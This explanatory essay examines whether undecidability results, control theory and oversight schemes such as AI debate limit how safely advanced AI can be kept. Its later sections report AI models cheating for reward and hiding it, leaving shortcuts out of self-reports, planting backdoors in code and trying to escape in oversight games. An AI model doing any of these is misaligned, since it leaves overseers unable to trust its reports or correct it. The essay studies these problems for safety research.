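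The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that can take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program will finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose someone had written one, called Halt. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input and does the following:

1. It runs Halt to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
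2. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if Halt answers that it will finish, and finishes if Halt answers that it will run forever, so Halt's answer is wrong in both cases.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing's result to prove that no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful, such as emptying a bank account. T can't harm anyone while isolated, so the new program does harm exactly when T finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to find out whether T finishes on I. Since no method can do that for every program and input, a perfect harm checker can't exist.

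Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Call the property P, and suppose that a program that runs forever without giving any output lacks it. Let q be a program that has P. For any program T and input I, one can write a program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does whatever q would do. This new program has P exactly when T finishes, so a checker for P would solve the halting problem. If P is "never gives a harmful output", the program that runs forever has P, and the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

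Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour, although Alfonseca and colleagues describe it as covering any non-trivial property of a program. A checker can easily decide some properties of a program's text, such as whether it is less than a thousand characters long. Designers can make use of this by writing an agent in a language that has no instruction for sending money. The agent then can't send any, however complicated its calculations are.

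### What people have concluded

Alfonseca and colleagues apply their proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that containing such a machine is impossible in principle.

The argument works for some machines, such as an errand agent that has full access to its principal's bank account and runs any program emailed to it. No checker can decide for every email whether the agent will empty the account. But a machine that can simulate every program doesn't have to act on the results. If the agent ran emailed programs on a separate computer with no access to the account, none of them could empty it.

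Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect more than 40 results, including Ashby's law and the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring preferences. They sort them into five groups:

- *deduction*, which includes Rice's theorem
- *induction*, where limited experience fits many explanations
- *indistinguishability*, where different causes produce the same data
- *trade-offs* between goals that conflict
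- *intractability*, where a solution exists but takes too long to find

Some claims on the survey's list are better proven than others. The survey marks Goodhart's law, which says that measures fail once people aim for them, as unproven. It marks the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions".

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, although probabilistic guarantees are possible. The better of their two reasons is that machines are part of a physical world whose basic rules we don't fully know. A proof that an agent never spends more than £60 applies to a description of the agent, and a faulty memory chip could make the real agent behave differently. Their other reason, the limits of deduction, is not enough, because those limits don't prevent a proof about a particular program, such as one that prints a fixed sentence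 and stops.

If some risk always remains, someone has to decide how much to accept. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that even when every available safety measure is in place, the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and its assessment must stay open to revision.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, makes a broader philosophical case. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI system will do and to make it meet safety requirements in every possible situation, and gives five obstacles:

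- *Incompleteness.* No machine can obey the order "Disobey this order".
- *Indeterminacy.* No set of rules fully captures morality, so nobody can write down the right choice for every case, such as a car that must either hit pedestrians or injure its passengers.
- *Incorrigibility.* A machine can be intelligent without being ethical, and may resist corrections that interfere with its goal.
- *Unverifiability.* By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness, meaning that whatever it proves is true.
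- *Incomputability.* This is the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues.

The paradoxical order seems harmless, since an agent can reply that the order makes no sense. Indeterminacy and incorrigibility are more serious, but neither rules out a proof of safety once someone has defined safety.

To illustrate Löb's theorem, Haider imagines a machine that acts only on proofs and has to design a more powerful successor. It can't prove that the successor will always act well if this requires proving that its own system of reasoning is sound. The theorem is about the strength of a machine's axioms, not its speed or intelligence, so a machine may be able to prove the soundness of a successor that thinks much faster but uses weaker axioms. But each generation then needs weaker axioms than the last.

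Haider recommends giving up on complete control and putting resources into detecting and limiting harmful behaviour. This is sensible, though the definition of complete control is so strict that hardly any technology would meet it.

### All programs or one program

The theorems rule out a checker that works for every program, but they leave open the possibility of a proof about a particular program. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy's general argument that people can't control advanced AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

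Suppose an agent searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and will empty its owner's bank account if it finds one. For most of 2026, nobody could prove that this agent was safe. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. There is no counterexample, so the agent will never empty the account. The halting problem is undecidable in general, but this case could still be settled.

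Someone can prove something about a machine without predicting everything it will do. For example, a programmer who can't predict a chess program's moves can still prove that all of them will be legal. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the work of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably, but that unpredictability wouldn't by itself rule out a proof of alignment.

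In any proof system that never proves anything false, some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless. If they all could, a checker could run a program in isolation while searching through all possible proofs, and it would eventually either detect harm or find a proof that the program never does any. The earlier proof rules out such a perfect harm checker.

Rice's theorem still allows a cautious checker that approves a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it is harmless. The checker will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. How much that matters depends on whether designers can build useful machines with such proofs, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether they can.

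### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no one can check arbitrary AI systems, and conclude that designers should build systems that people can check. They assume there is a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If a system always stops and its inputs are always L bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and use the judge to check every output.

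Both conditions matter. A guarantee of stopping isn't enough if inputs can be any length, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program T for n steps, and give a harmful output only if T has finished by then. This program always stops, but determining whether it is ever harmful would require determining whether T ever finishes.

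Checking every input is also impractical. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible messages of 100 characters, at 8 bits each. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting such a check to around 2⁸⁰ cases, which would take two weeks on a computer that could check a billion billion cases a second.

A more practical suggestion is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a safe default instead. For example, an errand agent might replace any order over £60 with a request for instructions. It is then very simple to prove that the agent never places an order over £60, even if nobody understands how it chooses what to buy. The proof doesn't show that its purchases will be any good, and the default may not be useful.

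The guarantee can fail when an agent runs in a loop. A language model usually writes until it produces a marker that ends the text, and developers also set a maximum length. But an agent may call the model repeatedly, and the judge might approve every step without assessing their combined effect. For example, a limit of £60 per order would allow ten orders of £50 each, which total £500. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that this only makes it possible to check the agent's alignment, and that an agent can stop on time and still be misaligned.

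### How hard is the check?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. One finite machine can be checked, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite systems. That is correct, but the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular statement for systems of every size at once, which people often do. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

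He also argues that checking even one finite machine can take too long. The worst cases are *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most researchers believe, no method can solve these cases in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. Gumbau Mezquita claims that, on the same assumption, the time must grow exponentially. This doesn't follow, because there are growth rates in between. For a problem of size 10,000, a method might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

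A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would once have supported his claim. It held that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any argument that checking AI must take exponential time now needs a different basis. The check might still take that long, since the refutation concerns 3-SAT and not the harder PSPACE problems. The refutation also doesn't affect Rice's theorem, which holds no matter how much time a checker has.

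### Machines that change themselves

A proof about one version of a machine may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, for a wide class of such rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rule will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of not changing in this way.

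He then concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no procedure can tell us whether the next one will be. His example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change leaves it able to answer only the input 0. This change makes every safe program unsafe, so a procedure that always answers "unsafe" is always right.

The conclusion does hold for some rules. Suppose each new version runs the old one and, if it finishes, empties a bank account. Even if all the old versions are harmless, deciding which new ones are harmful would solve the halting problem.

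Designers don't have to let a machine change itself in this way, however. Gumbau Mezquita describes several restrictions, such as allowing only a small set of changes or pausing the machine after each change to check it again. Another is *proof-carrying code*, where the machine must supply a proof of safety before it acts. The checker can be simple and fast because finding the proof, which is harder than checking it, is left to the machine. However, this restriction also blocks safe actions that the machine can't prove safe.

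In his view, each restriction sacrifices generality, quick checking or an exact guarantee. He overstates the case when he says that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. An errand agent, for example, could keep rewriting how it chooses shops and recipes but have no access to the part that blocks orders over £60. One proof about that part would cover every later version of the agent, as long as the agent still had no access to it.

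### Building the machine and its proof together

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to build AI systems with safety guarantees from the start, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*. It requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can audit.

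For the errand agent, the specification might be that no dish contains nuts. The world model would describe the shops and their labels. It could list the things people might do, such as a shop assistant substituting one sauce for another, without having to predict exactly what each person will do. The verifier would have to show that the dinner is free of nuts in every case on the list.

Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a proof that covers n steps. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system will meet its specification with a probability of at least

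(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if accurate models were possible. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate plans, but a clumsy system could also do serious damage by accident. People would also need to understand a model to trust a proof based on it, and the system's own model may be in a form they can't read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal world models as a research goal and describes them as still hard to build.

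It also suggests extracting some of what an AI system has learned and turning it into verified code. This wouldn't work for everything, just as a physicist can usually write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother.

Engineers already use proofs in narrower settings. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. According to its website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then test whether the production code behaves like the model. The proof covers the model, so its value for the real system partly depends on those tests.

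A correct proof may also rest on a premise that often fails. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested a certificate about how much edits to a text change a language model's numerical representation of it. The certificate was sound in every test, but the inequality it depends on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. Attackers choose their own inputs, so a certificate like this could be least useful against attacks, when people most need it.

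### What would the theorem say?

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a major obstacle to this. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community used several independent checkers to certify it within about a day.

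People can trust a proof they haven't read because checking a proof is a very different task from finding one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the *kernel*, checks each step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Microsoft originally developed the proof assistant Lean to verify software, and the same method would work for proofs about AI systems. The checker can be far simpler than the machine that wrote the proof, which is a further reason to doubt that verifying a machine's work requires an equally capable mind.

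The checkers also needed to know that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself and not an easier statement that only looked like it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The Lean community used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched the library's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

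Aligned behaviour has no formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification at all, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. Engineers routinely write limited specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding. But a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because the effects of advice depend on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but enforcing it would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

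If AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work of making a system safe will be deciding what to prove. Even if Claude proved that the errand agent always meets its specification, and Lean confirmed every step, the proof wouldn't protect a guest whose allergy was missing from the specification.

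## Can machines supply the oversight capacity that people lack?

The Lean community could trust a 17-million-line proof because machines did the checking. People can't express in Lean most of what they want from AI, so researchers have looked for ways that machines could help people judge other kinds of work, such as a medical recommendation or a large change to a program. Ashby proposed a general version of this idea in 1956, when he thought that a person could bring about far more selection than they could carry out themselves.

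### A small choice that sets off a large one

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) answers the objection that a machine can never do more than its designer because it can select only what the designer made it select. He says medieval engineers could have made the same argument about strength, since no machine gives out more work than a person puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace. Neither the shovelling nor the burning creates energy, but the burning releases far more of it.

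Ashby illustrates selection with a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener makes a small selection by picking a sieve, and the sieve makes a large one by separating the stones from the soil.

Ashby suspected that intelligence was mostly selection, because producing ideas is easy and the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. He calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, suitably coded, spell out a given short equation over 100,000 times a second. His design therefore connects a source of random variation to a device that rejects results until one meets the conditions it was built to test. The Homeostat, which he had already built, worked this way, changing the settings of four connected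 boxes until four needles stayed in the centre. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which ones would succeed.

Ashby hoped that a machine could search for a form of social organisation that stayed within limits people had set, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of over £500 a year for every family.

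Trying every possibility would take far too long. A thousand components with a hundred settings each have 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the machine can set each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. Halving the possibilities at each step is faster still. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ he estimated in the visible universe. With one yes-or-no question a second, each ruling out half of the remaining atoms, the search takes just over four minutes. But something has to answer each question correctly, and for a social problem, there may be nobody who can say which half contains the solution.

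Ashby was also clear that an amplifier gets its power from an outside source. He compares it to a boy who moves heavy weights by getting his father to lift them. Unlike the coal that powers a factory, a father can change his mind. The number of bits selected at each stage is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which of them an AI system resembles.

### Two machines and a judge

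*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using one AI system to check another. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point about the passport, instead of comparing every destination.

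An example from arithmetic shows how much a limited judge can check this way. There are 82,025 prime numbers below 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so if hers add up to 82,026, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it and finds that Alice's count is wrong. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob could not have won.

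A judge who can only check finished answers can get help with problems whose answers are easy to check. Irving and colleagues show that, after a debate of moderate length between two AI systems, a judge with the same computing power can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. Whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can settle.

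"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which a computer program acted as the judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two agents chose the pixels, each arguing for a different digit, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test arguments made in words, which can be phrased misleadingly.

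### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a circuit of a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate where the output doesn't follow from the inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits, and then checks its output and two inputs, which takes another 3. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most

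log₂ s + 3

bits, so doubling the size of the calculation adds one bit to the judge's work.

They prove that if a debate of moderate length can decide a problem at all, it can do so with a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, so some human reading always remains.

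This is very close to Ashby's plumber. The judge can settle a question about a million gates by reading 23 bits because Bob has done the searching. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, which allows other sources to supplement a person's selection, but the judge depends on Bob as the boy depends on his father. If Bob stays silent about an error he has seen, the judge still has a million gates to check.

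The number of bits also doesn't measure what the judge has to know beforehand. The judge in the proof knows how the whole circuit fits together and what each gate should do. In a debate about a large change to a program, the corresponding question might be which version of a library the company's servers run. A judge could look that up quickly, but would also have to understand why the answer decides the debate.

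### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, only one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. If Bob has to choose one step to challenge, he will pick the false one in only one debate out of a hundred on average, and Alice will win the rest. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it had appeared in experiments by 2020.

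Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules to deal with this problem. Alice still divides her claim into steps, but Bob now gives each step a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a step and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If she can't find the flaw either, she can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does, whereas the 2018 theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power.

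The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters. To be sure of winning, she needs a *stable* argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose Bob gives each of ten steps a 90% chance of being true. If the argument needs all ten, its conclusion could have any probability from 90% down to zero, and it is zero if exactly one step is always false. If the argument needs only any six of the ten, its conclusion is at least 80% likely, however the errors are related. The second argument is more stable because it doesn't depend on any single step.

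This is a sensible way to err, since the judge rejects some good advice but seldom accepts bad advice. The guarantee also covers only questions that have a checkable argument for the correct answer, whether that answer is yes or no. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently. Three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Measuring oversight across a gap

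None of these theorems gives the chance that a real overseer will catch a real model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it by having language models play four games. In each, one model (the "Houdini") tried to defeat oversight and another (the "Guard") tried to stop it. Engels and colleagues scored both roles with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard's chance of winning is

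1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. This let them estimate how well a Guard would do against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
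| Mafia | Vote out a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The games differed in how general ability affected each side, and these differences are as important as the low figures. In debate, better models made better judges but not more persuasive debaters, at least on the main set of questions. In the coding game, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. The stronger models' faults were no harder to notice, but those models more often wrote a program that still worked. In the escape game, the Guard improved with general ability and the Houdini hardly did, so the low success rate implies that the Guard started well behind.

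The estimates also cover oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table below applies the Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that ability helps both sides equally. In one case, equally able players have even odds, and in the other, the Guard has a 400-point head start.

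| Number of stages | Success in an even game | Success with a head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Stages help only if the task favours the overseer, and even then too many make oversight worse. The choice of task therefore matters a great deal, and Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks where the Guard starts ahead and gains more from ability than the Houdini does.

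The exact percentages deserve less weight because they come from lines fitted to games between models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. Role-playing an escape in a story told by a third model is also very different from escaping. But even the best figure falls far short of the standards that Engels and colleagues cite for other dangerous technologies, such as the US requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatal failure per 100,000 hours.

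### Reports that leave things out

Ashby's machine for improving society stops searching once a signal indicates that the conditions have been met. His theorem assumes that the signal appears only when they have been met. If the signal for violent crime came from police records, the machine might mistakenly settle on a society where victims had stopped going to the police, however much capacity it had.

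Training can create a similar problem. Paul Christiano, who wrote the debate paper with Irving and Amodei, gave a series of lectures in November 2026, published by Christiano and Wiblin. He argues that current training methods produce AI models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Overseers know less about a model that hides its cheating than about one that cheats openly.

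To see what this could do to an overseer, imagine a model that reports on its own work. It takes a forbidden shortcut on exactly half of its tasks, both before and after developers start to penalise the shortcuts it reports, and it never reports one it didn't take. Suppose it leaves out 10% of its shortcuts before the penalty and 40% afterwards:

| Shortcuts left out | Tasks with a reported shortcut | Chance that a clean report hides one | Information per report |
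|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 9% | 0.76 bits |
| 40% | 30% | 29% | 0.40 bits |

The model behaves as badly as before, but an overseer who counted reported shortcuts would think it had improved. Hiring more people to read the reports wouldn't help, because the reports don't contain the missing information. The overseers would have to look at the work itself, or have another machine do so.

Debate adds a second machine, but it also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Christiano is now pessimistic about current methods more generally, and argues that nobody can yet rely on any proposed fix for cheating.

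### What a system can do and what it will do

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do. A heater powerful enough for the coldest night of the year will still leave the room cold that night if someone has set it never to run at full power. They argue that Ashby's law is about effective variety. This fits the entropy form of the law, in which a regulator's moves count only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance.

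The distinction is useful for machines that oversee other machines. Suppose a household gets a second agent to audit its errand agent's purchases. The auditor may be able to recognise every overpriced item, but if it earns a commission from the store where the errand agent shops, it may not report any of them. A test of whether the auditor can spot high prices would measure its intrinsic variety, but not whether it reports what it finds.

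Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. They exclude goals that would be met anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. On their account, a person or group in control needs four things:

- They can set goals, and change or abandon them later.
- They have a working loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
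- The system they use has enough variety to deal with what gets in its way.
- The goals of its parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

Ashby's law covers only the third of these. A company could have overseer models that catch every fault and still lose control because its managers no longer know what they want or because nobody acts on the warnings. The list is a framework, not a theorem, so it doesn't show that these four things are always enough.

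They also describe a trade-off in which rules that keep a part of a system in line with the whole often reduce what that part can do. An errand agent that may use only three approved shops is easier to supervise, but it can't buy dinner when all three are shut. Some restrictions avoid this trade-off because they remove only useless actions. For example, Ashby's butler could lock up the whisky and still please all his guests.

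Chin and colleagues think control is never complete, because no control loop works perfectly, no system has a response to everything, and anyone who delegates gives up some power. But they argue that people can lose control of small things while keeping control of larger ones. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a valley without directing each sheep. They also point out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when a coding agent accidentally shuts down a service that many businesses rely on.

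### Handing over decisions

In November 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued in public about how much a machine should decide. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected many of the statements. Axios had reported that some executives were pushing back against the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which it called common inside Anthropic. Critics of that view told Axios that it was a slippery slope to giving up free will. Mowshowitz found this framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses a coding agent already lets it make some decisions.

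Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another author of the debate paper, rejected the view that Axios had associated with him. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination, and the same applies to government by AI. He thinks more automation is often good for tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he distinguished from governing. He made an exception for building new AI systems, because Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

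The arguments on the other side are mostly about competition. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that committing to AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up handing more of themselves over to it whatever their original goals. Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover, but he thinks the suggested alternatives are all either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI at all.

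The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would need to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from becoming capable of endangering the world. He doesn't think the current path leads to that outcome. Mowshowitz objects that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Christiano wants developers to slow down now. He argues that an AI takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died, and he puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could. He calls any such figure a subjective opinion because there is no model or past record to derive it from.

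None of these positions rests on a formal limit. Amodei's main argument would apply even if machines governed very well. Mowshowitz and roon predict how companies and governments will behave under pressure. Barak's plan depends on whether overseers can stay ahead of the systems they oversee, which is closer to what Engels and colleagues tried to measure than to anything Ashby or Turing proved.

Ashby's theory implies that limited capacity alone doesn't force people to hand over their goals, because they can name a target in a few bits and leave the rest to an obedient machine. But it doesn't define the boundary between setting a goal and carrying out a task. In his plan for society, people would name three conditions, and the machine would choose among all the societies that met them, some of which might allow strikes while others banned them. Amodei would presumably regard the machine's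 choice as part of governing.

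## Do these limits show that advanced AI cannot be kept safe?

Some writers argue that a formal limit makes it impossible to keep a sufficiently advanced machine safe, however well people design it and however many other machines help to oversee it. The two fullest versions of this argument come from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Forrest Landry, a systems theorist whose work Remmelt Ellen has presented to AI safety researchers. Both arguments draw on real limits to control, but they rely on steps that no theorem proves.

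### Yampolskiy's argument

*On Controllability of AI* deals with what Yampolskiy considers the hardest case, a superintelligent machine that keeps improving itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People could control such a machine in four ways. It could obey orders literally, obey them with common sense, do what the person probably wants, or decide for itself what is best for the person.
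2. None of these gives people both complete safety and complete control.
3. Proven results in many fields also rule out complete control.
4. So nobody can completely control such a machine.
5. When a failure could end humanity, anything less than complete control is unsafe.
6. So nobody can keep such a machine safe.

He illustrates the four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. If it uses common sense, it pulls over at the side. If it serves the passenger's probable wishes, it drives on to the next place with a toilet. If it decides for itself, it takes the passenger to a gym, because the passenger would benefit from exercise.

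The case for premise 2 is uneven. Yampolskiy objects to literal obedience because no machine can obey the order "Disobey!", which is true but poses no danger. He is right that people give up control if the machine decides everything. For the two kinds of control in between, he describes a trade-off in which people lose control as machines become more capable and autonomous, and he equates more autonomy with less safety. But a car that brakes by itself when a child runs into the road is more autonomous than one that waits for its driver, and it is usually safer. The trade-off may still get worse as machines become more capable, but that is a prediction he does not prove.

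He also argues that people who keep control of a powerful machine may give it harmful orders, and that a machine that refused such orders would take control away from everyone else. Harmful orders are a real danger, but a machine can refuse them and still obey other orders. A bank's computers stop customers from emptying other people's accounts but still carry out customers' instructions for their own accounts.

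### Do the theorems apply?

For premise 3, Yampolskiy surveys results from 13 fields, including economics and astronomy. He argues that solving the control problem would contradict several established results. This follows only if safety requires what those results rule out.

In control theory, a system is *controllable* if some signal can move it into every possible state, and *observable* if its internal state can be inferred from its outputs. Many systems are neither. But safety means staying out of bad states, which doesn't require being able to reach every other state. A furnace can heat a house safely even though it can't cool it to −40°C. Likewise, a hidden state matters for safety only if it can lead to harm.

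Yampolskiy writes that people can't model superintelligent systems, and that Ashby showed that control requires such a model. Under Conant and Ashby's theorem, even a regulator with one fixed response counts as a model, so the theorem doesn't require overseers to understand the whole machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Ashby for a similar maxim, that the controlling system needs at least as much "expressivity" as the controlled one, but his law doesn't imply this. Yampolskiy adds that a machine needs enormous variety to act safely in the real world, and that nobody could limit its outputs without removing this variety. That depends on which outputs people limit. For example, an errand agent that can't place an order over £60 can still come up with any number of recipes.

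He also quotes Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which relates how much a controller can reduce uncertainty to how much information it has. The theorem doesn't show that overseers can't get enough information, or that they have to remove all the uncertainty. He also cites a proof from physics, by David Wolpert, that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The proof only rules out mutual control, so one device could still control the other.

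Yampolskiy concedes that designers could in theory get around Rice's theorem by building a particular machine to be safe, but he doubts that they will. A leading machine-learning conference might have 10,000 attendees, of whom about 100 go to its safety workshop. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have at most a 9% chance of building the first general AI. He concludes that we have a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary one.

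Rice's theorem has no bearing on this estimate of who will build the machine. The estimate assumes that every researcher outside the safety workshop would ignore safety. It also assumes that the chance of success depends on the number of researchers, although a few large companies build the strongest models. Even if its designers neglected safety, the machine would be one particular program, which other people could test, restrict or refuse to run.

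Control theory identifies limits, but it also has methods for coping with complexity. *Out of Control* (2025) responds to the objection that AI is too complex for control theory by arguing that engineers already apply the theory to robot swarms and networks whose overall behaviour emerges from many interactions. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same methods would work on a large language model.

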